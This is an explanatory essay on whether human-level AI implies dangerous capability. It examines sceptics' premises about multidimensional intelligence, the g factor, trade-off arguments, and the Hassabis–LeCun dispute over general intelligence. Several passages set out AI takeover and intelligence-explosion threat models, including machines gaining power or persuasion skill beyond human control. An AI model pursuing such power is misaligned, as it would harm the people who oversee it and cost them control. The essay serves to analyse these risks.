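# Whether human-level intelligence implies dangerous capability

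## The argument and its terms

Human-level artificial intelligence loosely means an AI system that matches people in mental ability. Many writers on AI risk treat it as a threshold at which a useful tool might become a threat. Some sceptics deny that the threshold means much. They argue that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, and that people are good at some and bad at others. Brilliant academics, for example, seldom run large organisations. These sceptics conclude that a machine that matched people would pose about as much danger as a person does, which is usually little.

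Sceptics mostly make this case informally. As numbered premises it runs:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions. It is a set of abilities, not a single quantity.
2. People are uneven across those abilities, and academic competence (skill at well-defined problems that come with the needed information and a checkable answer) does not guarantee practical competence (skill at real tasks whose goals and information one must find along the way).
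3. So a machine that matches people need not excel at everything.
4. Severe danger requires excelling at nearly everything, or else at the practical business of gaining power.
5. So human-level intelligence does not imply dangerous capability, meaning an ability that would let a system, or someone using it, cause severe harm.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 need evidence. Steps 3 and 5 are inferences, and the inference to 5 works by counterexample. Write H for "matches people", E for "excels at nearly everything", P for "excels at gaining power" and D for "has a dangerous capability". Premise 4 is then D → (E or P). If a machine could have H but neither E nor P, it would lack D by premise 4, and that one possible case would show that H does not imply D. Step 3 rules out only E, so the argument also needs the second half of premise 2, on academic and practical competence, to rule out P.

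The conclusion that human-level intelligence does not entail dangerous capability could be true even if nearly every human-level machine were dangerous. Similarly, being a bird does not entail being able to fly, but most birds can. Showing that a human-level machine is unlikely to be dangerous requires knowing which abilities occur together in the machines that companies actually build. The claim that human-level machines are safe is stronger still, since a single dangerous one would refute it, and the chance of there being one rises as more are built. Suppose, for illustration, that one human-level system in a hundred had a dangerous capability, and that developers built a hundred systems whose abilities varied independently. The chance that at least one of them had a dangerous capability would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

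Each premise depends on a different kind of evidence. Premise 1 depends on whether minds can be ranked on one scale, and therefore on how psychologists interpret the general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in people's test scores. Research on people's academic and practical competence tests premise 2. Measurements of how much AI systems' abilities vary across tasks are relevant to step 3. Premise 4 raises four questions: how many abilities a harmful act requires; what AI systems can already do in hacking, biology and persuasion; whether strong ability combined with weak judgement could cause severe harm; and how much power, if any, a single mind gains from its intelligence.

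### The ladder

Sceptics object to a picture of intelligence as a ladder, with animals on the low rungs, people some way up and machines climbing past them. Its usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Later writers often leave out that condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the full sentence.

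Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a long line representing intelligence. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have brains of the same design, while a chimpanzee's differs far more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged much further to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Yudkowsky's comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom thinks the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all areas of thought. Bostrom said "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station" in a 2015 talk,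 *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, meaning that machine intelligence would not stop increasing once it reached the human level.

The distance between levels of intelligence makes a large practical difference. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) compares two invented scales on which machines gain two points a year. If the average person scores 100 and Einstein 200, machines take fifty years to cross the gap, but if the average person scores 98 and Einstein 100, they take one year. On the second scale, a harmless human-level machine would offer little reassurance because it would not stay at human level for long, and the five steps above don't address that worry. Alexander also argues that persuasion is a skill that a sufficiently intelligent machine might well have, so he rejects the image of AI as a nerd who is brilliant at technology but hopeless with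 people.

Believers in the ladder know that a system can be strong in one ability and weak in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical critique of the ladder, quote Bostrom's remark that bats beat people at interpreting sonar and calculators beat them at arithmetic. Bostrom was concerned with machines general enough to replace people across the board. The argument for an intelligence explosion also doesn't strictly need a ladder. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first states Good's version in stages: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, then AI beyond the most intelligent human, then AI as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He then rebuilds the argument without any overall measure of intelligence. This version needs only one ability that can improve itself, such as programming, where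 better programmers build still better programmers, and some other ability that rises along with it. Sceptics who reject the ladder must still address whether the abilities people worry about, such as creating weapons or taking over the world, would rise too, which in Chalmers's view is a substantive question.

The best-known attack on the ladder is Kevin Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, makes five claims:

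1. Intelligence is not a single dimension, so it is meaningless to call a machine "smarter than humans".
2. People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either.
3. Cost will limit how closely anyone can copy human thinking in another material.
4. No dimension of intelligence extends without limit.
5. Intelligence is only one of the factors that drive progress.

Kelly points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns. He adds that machines already beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and he expects the same of minds. Kelly was writing about superhuman AI, but sceptics about human-level AI borrow his claims that intelligence has many dimensions, that no mind is general-purpose,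 and that there are limits to what intelligence can bring about. His claims about cost and upper limits concern the separate question of how far AI can go.

### Four meanings of "human-level"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. People use the term in at least four senses, and the strength of the argument differs for each.

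The loosest meaning of "human-level" is average parity on a combined score. Take five abilities on which the average person scores 100 each: writing, arithmetic, programming, persuasion and planning. Machine A scores 170, 170, 60, 50 and 50. Machine B scores 60, 50, 170, 170 and 50. Both average 100, so both are human-level. A could be a harmless writing assistant, while B's skill at programming and persuasion could make it an effective online fraudster. On this meaning, A supports the sceptics' conclusion that human-level intelligence does not imply dangerous capability, but B counts against the claim that human-level is safe. The tie also depends on weighting the abilities equally. If programming counts double, A drops to 93 and B climbs to 112. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find this problem with every combined score, since for any set of weights there is another, about as plausible, that gives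 a very different answer.

If "human-level" means matching people at every ability, the machine has no weak spots, and the argument depends on which people set the standard. A machine that matched the average person at each task would be competent but unexceptional, and the argument would go through. A machine that matched the best virologist at virology, the best negotiator at negotiation and so on would be unlike anyone who has ever lived. It would excel at everything by definition, so step 3 would fail, and so would the argument. Google DeepMind describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which does not specify which humans.

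Some people measure AI against paid work instead. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), object to defining AGI as the ability to do a large share of economically useful human work. A system that handled bookkeeping, translation and customer service might do a sizeable share of that work without threatening anyone's life. A system that could do every job could also break into computer networks, as some people are hired to do by the companies that own them, and run election campaigns. Because most jobs require practical competence, such a system would have more than book knowledge, and the second half of premise 2 would offer little reassurance.

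The last sense of "human-level" is a humanlike ability profile, meaning a humanlike set of scores on separate abilities. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. Such a machine might have the strengths and gaps of one ordinary schoolteacher. Billions of people already have minds roughly like that, and very few of them could do severe harm alone, so the sceptics' conclusion looks safest here. It may also matter least here, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, which never passes through a humanlike stage. They compare overall parity to the three-quarter mark on a mountain, which hikers can pass by different paths, though they doubt that intelligence has any such mark. Schneider warns that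 anyone who waits for a humanlike machine as the sign that superintelligence is near might be caught off guard.

### The claim that human-level AI already exists

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work across philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), that it does. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson's account for UC San Diego says they look for breadth across fields and depth within them, and sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem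 solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In their assessment, the leading large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) had reached the first two. They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no individual person has either.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that success on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, is not general intelligence. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that developers increasingly train for them, and that a system can reach the right answer by a process that fails in slightly different conditions. They cite a comparison in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended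 to answer confidently anyway. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects instead that engineers know these models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding.

Vannacci's reply matters little to the question of danger because, as Chalmers notes, a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was truly intelligent. The other reply, that systems are unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, matters more. Unreliability could ruin a long, complicated plan, though it could also make a system careless. Some of the dispute is about words. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, observed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do and then call it bias to require a body or motor control. Chen and colleagues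 are arguing for something close to average parity with an individual person, while their critics want dependable performance in new settings, which is a much stricter standard. If Chen and colleagues are right on their own terms, human-level systems have been in public use since at least early 2026, and anyone who wants to know whether they are dangerous can test them.

### Capability, propensity and power

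A capability is something a system can do. A propensity is something it tends to do, and power is the means to bring about outcomes: money, authority, equipment, other people's cooperation. A good locksmith can open most front doors on the street, but to commit a burglary he would also need the wish to steal and a chance to do it unseen. Chalmers makes the same distinction when he writes that someone with a capacity will use it given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances.

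Informal versions of the sceptical case often confuse capability, propensity and power. "Professors don't rule the world" is about power, and "Why would it want to hurt us?" is about propensity. Step 5 is about capability alone, so neither remark supports it directly. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Brundage summarises, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goals, so human-level intelligence is very little evidence of what a machine will try to do. Chen and colleagues also separate intelligence from autonomy, comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. An oracle with no wishes of its own can still have a dangerous capability, because the person who consults it can supply the motive.

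Power depends heavily on other people. Grace (2022) observes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that what anyone can do with society's knowledge varies enormously with whether others employ them, listen to them or elect them president, and that people may choose to give AI systems little of this support. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a long causal chain separates gains in AI capability from effects on society. The line between ability and circumstances is not always sharp. Chalmers admits that a lack of resources can count as either bad circumstances or a missing capacity, and a chemist without a laboratory is hard to classify under any definition. Premise 4 still depends on the distinction, because skill at gaining power is an ability, and a system could have a lot of it while its owners still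 controlled all its access and funding.

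## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

Premise 1 is that intelligence is a set of abilities, not a single quantity. A century of mental testing seems to count against this, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, and a single number can summarise a good part of anyone's results. But that number describes people and may not apply to machines.

### The general factor in people

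The British psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's school grades and found that children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, attributed this to a general intelligence, which psychologists now call the general factor, or g. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. Few results in psychology have held up so well. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. The psychologists Warne and Burningham analysed data sets from 31 countries and found that 96.9% of the data sets fitted a general factor, according to Utah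 Valley University.

One common way to extract g is to compute the first principal component of the test scores. The researcher rescales each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, then calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variance. *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?* describes this component as the composite that accounts for the largest possible percentage of the variance across all the tests. Its weights are the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and its share of the variance is the largest eigenvalue divided by the number of tests.

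Modest correlations across many pairs of tests add up to a large general factor. Suppose every pair among five tests correlates at 0.4. The tests are interchangeable, so they all get the same weight. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, and the first component accounts for 2.6/5, or 52%, of the variance, even though any two of the tests share only 16% of theirs (0.4 squared). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the first component's usual share at 40 to 60%, while *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* puts it at around 40%.

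A person's scores can still vary considerably from test to test. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, people who scored 130 on the composite of these five tests would average about 122 on each one. Roughly a third of them would score either below 111 or above 132 on any given test.

Psychologists usually describe this mixture as a hierarchy. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model has g at the top, a handful of broad abilities below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, applied the model to the results of 1,112 Hungarians aged 12 to 90 on a widely used intelligence test. They sorted its 15 subtests into five broad abilities: accumulated knowledge, reasoning about new problems, visual and spatial ability, working memory, and processing speed. These broad abilities correlate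 with one another, which is why the model places g above them. Premise 1 is true of people on this model, but it leaves out how strongly their abilities correlate. The g score is also fairly robust. Krakauer reports that when researchers build different test batteries independently, the g scores from them correlate at more than 0.95. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g also predicts school achievement, job performance and how long people live.

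The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected this picture in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*. He proposed that people have several largely independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising patterns in nature. Sceptics about AI like this theory because it implies that a brilliant mathematician is no more likely than anyone else to be a good negotiator. The positive manifold is the main evidence against it, since tests of independent intelligences should barely correlate. In 2006 the psychologists Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 people two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The tests of thinking, including the verbal, spatial and mathematical ones, shared a substantial general factor, while tests of bodily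 skill were much more weakly related to it. Gardner may therefore have been right that bodily skill is separate from mathematical ability, but he was wrong to treat more similar abilities, such as verbal and mathematical ability, as largely independent.

### What might cause the correlations

Schmank and colleagues point out that if all the tests correlate positively, a general factor (g) follows mathematically, so finding one is no evidence that a single ability caused the correlations. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) use two examples to explain the difference between a common cause and a summary. Several mediocre thermometers rise and fall together because the temperature affects them all. An economic index also summarises measurements that move together, but it doesn't cause any of them. Psychologists disagree about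 whether g is more like the temperature or the index.

Spearman thought of g, the general factor of intelligence, as a real physical quantity, like temperature. He described it as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers proposed that it was the speed of mental processing or the efficiency of a particular brain network. The main objection is that after a century of research nobody has established what g physically is.

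Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability. If the mind had 100 small processes that varied independently from person to person, and each test drew on 40 of them at random, two tests would share 16 processes on average. Their scores would correlate at 16/40, or 0.4, as in the five-test example. On this account, known as sampling theory, a test that measured only one process would not correlate with tests of other processes. A modern version, process overlap theory, gives the largest role to executive processes such as controlling attention, which many different tasks require. Critics of sampling theory object that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, and that some very narrow tests are good measures of g. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence for these criticisms is robust.

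Their own theory, mutualism, comes from ecology. Abilities help one another grow during childhood, as when a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier and better reasoning helps a child work out what new words mean. Write xᵢ for the level of ability i, Kᵢ for the limit it would reach alone, aᵢ for its growth rate and Mᵢⱼ for how much ability j helps it. The growth of each ability is then

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

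where the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which gives xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. Take two abilities whose limits are unrelated and equally variable, and let each help the other with a strength of 0.2. Their final levels correlate at 2 × 0.2/(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.38, although nothing general was there at the start. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that g is already stable in three-year-olds, when mutualism would predict weaker correlations, and van der Maas and Kan published a rebuttal. Van der Maas and colleagues concede that all three explanations could be partly right.

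Which explanation of g is correct affects what we should expect of machines. If g were something like raw processing speed, giving a machine more of it might improve all its abilities at once. If the correlations come from overlapping processes in human brains, or from the way children develop, there is no particular reason to expect the same pattern in a machine with a different design and training.

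### Why g does not rank species or machines

Psychologists calculate g from differences among people, so an ability that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to it. Almost every adult can hold a conversation, so that ability barely affects anyone's rank on g, even though it separates people from every other species. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* likewise describes "intelligence" as one of several terms for differences in people's thinking skills. Van der Maas and colleagues also warn that a single factor in people's scores doesn't imply a single intelligence module in the brain.

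So mental testing gives little support to the idea of a ladder that runs from mouse to Einstein. Krakauer notes some evidence for a general factor in mice, but that factor only ranks mice against other mice. Researchers have also found general factors when they compare AI models with one another, and those can't place a model on the human scale either. Human intelligence tests aren't a reliable guide to a machine's other abilities, just as the relationship between height and weight in adults isn't a reliable guide to the weight of a lamp post. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests. But solving such puzzles correlates with other abilities at best "in one species", and a machine might have learned to solve them without acquiring those abilities.

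### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

So g does not show that all minds can be ranked on one scale. Kevin Kelly goes further and argues in an essay at The Technium that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution. Kelly regards bacteria, cockroaches and people as equally evolved because they have all reproduced successfully for about three billion years. He adds that no one has a measure that could show whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and that ranking minds is difficult for the same reason.

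A small example with four abilities shows where he is right. Profile B is the human standard, which scores 100 on each ability. Machine A is superb at mathematics, good at programming, weak at persuasion and hopeless at planning. Developers later release an improved version of A.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Persuasion | Planning | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Total with weights reversed |
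|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 160 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Profile B (human) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Later machine A | 200 | 160 | 120 | 110 | 163 | 132 |

Weighting mathematics most heavily gives the original A a score of 120 and ranks it above people. Reversing the weights gives it 80 and ranks it below them, and equal weights produce a tie. Kelly's claim holds up well for these two profiles, because which one counts as smarter depends on how much someone values each ability.

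The later version of A, unlike the earlier one, beats B on every ability, by 100, 60, 20 and 10 points. The gap between their totals is a weighted sum of these four margins, so it is positive for any positive weights. One profile dominates another when it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one, and a dominant profile comes out ahead under every positive weighting. "Smarter" then has a clear meaning even though intelligence has four dimensions, so some pairs of minds can be ranked, though not all.

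*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes this argument with baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting hard. The reply's author is worse than every major-league centre fielder at each of these skills, and so readily admits that they are all better at playing centre field. The author expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, with a long period in which each is better at something. A commenter objected that everyone knows the component skills of centre field, but there is no agreed list of the components of intelligence.

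That objection has some force, because dominance needs no weights but still requires a list of abilities. If we add a fifth ability, folding laundry, at which the later A scores 90, it no longer dominates. Longer lists make dominance rarer. If abilities varied independently, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds dominated the other would be 1 in 8 on four abilities and about 1 in 500,000 on twenty. But losing dominance because of one minor ability changes very little. If the other four abilities share the remaining weight equally, laundry would need about 83% of the total weight before people scored higher overall. There are many cases between complete dominance and a real tie in which only an eccentric weighting would favour people.

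*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a reply on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning of extinction from AI, compares siblings with different skills. It says that if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no way to say who is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand things, it seems "a little silly" to insist that they are equally smart. Counting skills is unreliable, since anyone can divide composing into two thousand smaller skills and reverse the result. But the reply goes on to say that what matters is whether machines surpass people at skills of immense practical importance, which can be judged without a count or an overall score.

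Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks Kelly's critics don't need to show that one mind is better than another in every ability. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he agrees that it is meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with that of Google's search engine. But he says chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", whose survival now depends on what people choose to allow.

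Even if Russell is wrong about chimpanzee memory, the argument works with any ability at which an animal beats people, such as a bat's sonar. It shows that one species can be at the mercy of another without being worse at everything. It doesn't show which abilities give humans power over other animals, or whether a single person has them. A person alone in a forest has no great power over chimpanzees. Premise 4, about what severe danger requires, therefore needs separate evidence. But a sceptic can't conclude that there is nothing to fear merely because intelligence has many dimensions and can't be ranked on one scale.

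### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept more of Kelly's case than Russell does, and they give it a firmer basis. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers more kinds of goals and environments. Because there are countless goals and environments and no correct list of them, they consider every combined score arbitrary. People look general only because the usual list consists of things people do. In the deep sea or the middle of the sky, almost all human plans fail. Dismissing a chess program because it can't find its way to city hall is as unfair as a dolphin judging people by their echolocation.

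They also think people will probably stay ahead at some things as long as machines and people work in different ways, even if machines become extremely good at the tasks "in which WEIRD graduate students and professors have historically taken pride". (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) On this view, a machine is unlikely to surpass people at every ability, which makes it easy to accept step 3 of the sceptics' argument, that a machine matching people need not excel at everything.

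The theory is less helpful to sceptics who conclude from a machine's absurd mistake that it can't be very capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss programs that label pictures, which will confidently mislabel a picture that researchers have altered too slightly for a person to notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither a bizarre failure on one task nor an excellent IQ score shows how capable a system is in general. If they are right, the only way to find out whether a machine has a particular dangerous ability is to test for it.

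The weakest part of their case is their citation of Gardner's observations of "poor correlations" among people's intellectual skills. Most of the skills that psychologists test correlate positively with one another, a pattern called the positive manifold, which contradicts Gardner's claim for those skills. They could drop the claim without much loss, because they could infer little about machines from correlations within one species.

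### Whether every strength has a price

Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argue that the gaps should be permanent. Kelly compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does several things passably but none very well. He treats this as a law of engineering: "You cannot optimize every dimension." Hoel, writing in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, calls it the No Free Lunch principle, after theorems that the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

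The theorems concern averages over all possible problems. Suppose a program is given the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next one. Among all the sequences that begin this way, exactly half continue with 0 and half with 1, so a program that follows the pattern and guesses 0 does no better on average than one that tosses a coin. Likewise, any method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

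The theorems therefore don't imply that a machine good at chemistry must be bad at persuasion. A pattern-finder does worse mostly on problems without usable patterns, which nobody needs to solve. Hoel acknowledges that the theorems treat every possible problem alike, however unlikely it is to come up, and he prefers to rest his case on a looser principle that also covers evolution and engineering. His main analogy is a "superorganism" fitter than every living thing in that thing's own environment. It would have to survive heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal famous for its toughness) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that such a creature could not exist, though it is easy to define. He also cites work by Julian Togelius, who tested game-playing programs on a range of computer games and found none that did well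 on all of them.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, give a more technical version. They cite negative transfer, in which training one network on several tasks makes it worse at some of them because the tasks compete for the same internal capacity. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its developers focused entirely on that problem. They argue that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than a specialist. They make an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization" by sending each task to a dedicated part of itself. Such a system would look like a generalist from the outside. It would still need more computing power, but there would be much less reason to expect it to have weak spots.

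A trade-off constrains only a mind that has reached its limit. The original profiles A and B each total 400 points, so if 400 were the limit, A could gain at planning only by losing elsewhere. The later A totals 590, which would require a higher limit. Neither Kelly nor Hoel shows that people are near the limit for minds in general. One reader told Hoel that his principle had not stopped humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader added that the speed of light limits all machines, but they can still be very fast by human standards.

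In the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura replies to both men with reasons to think the human limits are peculiar to biology. A bigger brain needs more energy, gives off more heat, and has to fit through the birth canal of an animal that walks upright. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons might process information better, but human neurons are already close to the size at which they begin to fire at random. Evolution also selected people for having children and getting along in groups, not for understanding and changing the world on a large scale. A data centre has limits on energy and heat too, but its builders can add another building. Kaura also suggests that a machine could switch between styles of thinking as the task required, so trade-offs that are permanent in people might be temporary for it.

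Kaura's other argument is that human abilities correlate positively, when trade-offs would lead one to expect the opposite. This is less decisive than it looks, because trade-offs can exist within each person while differences in total resources hide them across the population. Rich people, for example, tend to have both bigger houses and more expensive cars, although money spent on a house can't be spent on a car. But this defence of Kelly and Hoel concedes that a mind with enough extra resources can be better at nearly everything, and developers keep giving machines more resources.

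In a note added later to his 2017 essay, Hoel still considers true superintelligence impossible. But he acknowledges that single AI systems now do well at many tasks without switching between separate modules, and he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. Hoel, one of the main proponents of the trade-off argument, has therefore largely conceded that a machine could match people across the full range of tasks, though the argument was always mainly about how far machines could surpass people.

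### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had the same dispute in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people only seem general to themselves. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because human memory is too small to search through many possible sequences of moves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

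Hassabis calls the brain general because it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, much as a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) can run any program. He thinks AI foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, have the same property. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, and he doesn't claim that anyone has universal intelligence, which would mean performing well in every environment a computer could simulate. He was struck that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

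Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reply to this in their paper. They doubt that brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, but argue that even if they are, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is good at chess compared with other people, but an ordinary computer can run a program that beats him easily.

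Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Both accept that people are specialised in practice and can learn a remarkable range of things. Hassabis calls that range general because of what it could include in principle, while LeCun rejects the term because of what the range leaves out in practice. They also agreed that AI had not reached human level at the time. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis considered existing systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. A few weeks later, a *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues argued the opposite, that such systems already existed.

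LeCun also argues that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. That claim is about propensity, and its truth doesn't depend on whether general intelligence exists. His view of generality also gives no reason to expect AI to be less capable of harm. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They deny that people or machines are general, but a system that met their definition could learn to outperform people at hacking, persuasion or designing a virus.

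## Academic and practical competence in people

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about premise 2, that academic competence does not guarantee practical competence. The American psychologist Ulric Neisser drew the contrast in 1976, in a chapter called *General, Academic, and Artificial Intelligence*, and Robert Sternberg of Yale later built a theory of practical intelligence on it. Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg (2002), in *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence*, a report for the US Army, list seven ways in which academic and practical problems tend to differ:

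| Academic problems | Practical problems |
|---|---|
| Someone else has formulated them | The solver has to formulate or reformulate them |
| Well defined | Poorly defined |
| Come with all the information needed | Lack some of the information needed |
| One correct answer | Several acceptable answers, each with drawbacks |
| One correct method | Several possible methods |
| Detached from ordinary experience | Part of everyday experience |
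| Little interest in themselves | Personally important |

A physics exam gives students the weight of the block and the angle of the slope, and the examiner already knows the answer. A shopkeeper whose sales have fallen must first work out what the problem is. It could be the prices, the staff or a new supermarket nearby, and every remedy has drawbacks. Many problems mix academic and practical features. The proof of a new theorem can be checked, but there is no set method for finding it, and a tax return is an everyday problem with an official solution.

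Sternberg defines practical intelligence as the ability to find a good fit with one's surroundings, by adapting to them, changing them or leaving for better ones. This is broader than the skill at gaining power that premise 4 is about. A nurse who keeps a chaotic ward running has great practical competence but may have no talent for getting promoted.

### Arithmetic at the stall and on paper

Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, studied five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil, four boys and a girl aged 9 to 15. An interviewer posed as a customer and asked what various purchases would cost. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test based on the same problems, presented as word problems or bare sums. The children correctly answered 98.2% of the 63 questions at the stall. On the 99 formal test questions, they got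 73.7% of the word problems and 36.8% of the bare sums right.

The children used different methods in the two settings. One 12-year-old, asked the price of ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, knew that three cost 105, added three more to get 210, and kept adding until he reached 350. The school method is to put a zero after the 35. On paper, the children tried to follow school procedures and often confused the steps for addition with those for multiplication. The formal test always came second, so practice should have raised the scores on it. This makes the drop more convincing, although five children are a very small sample.

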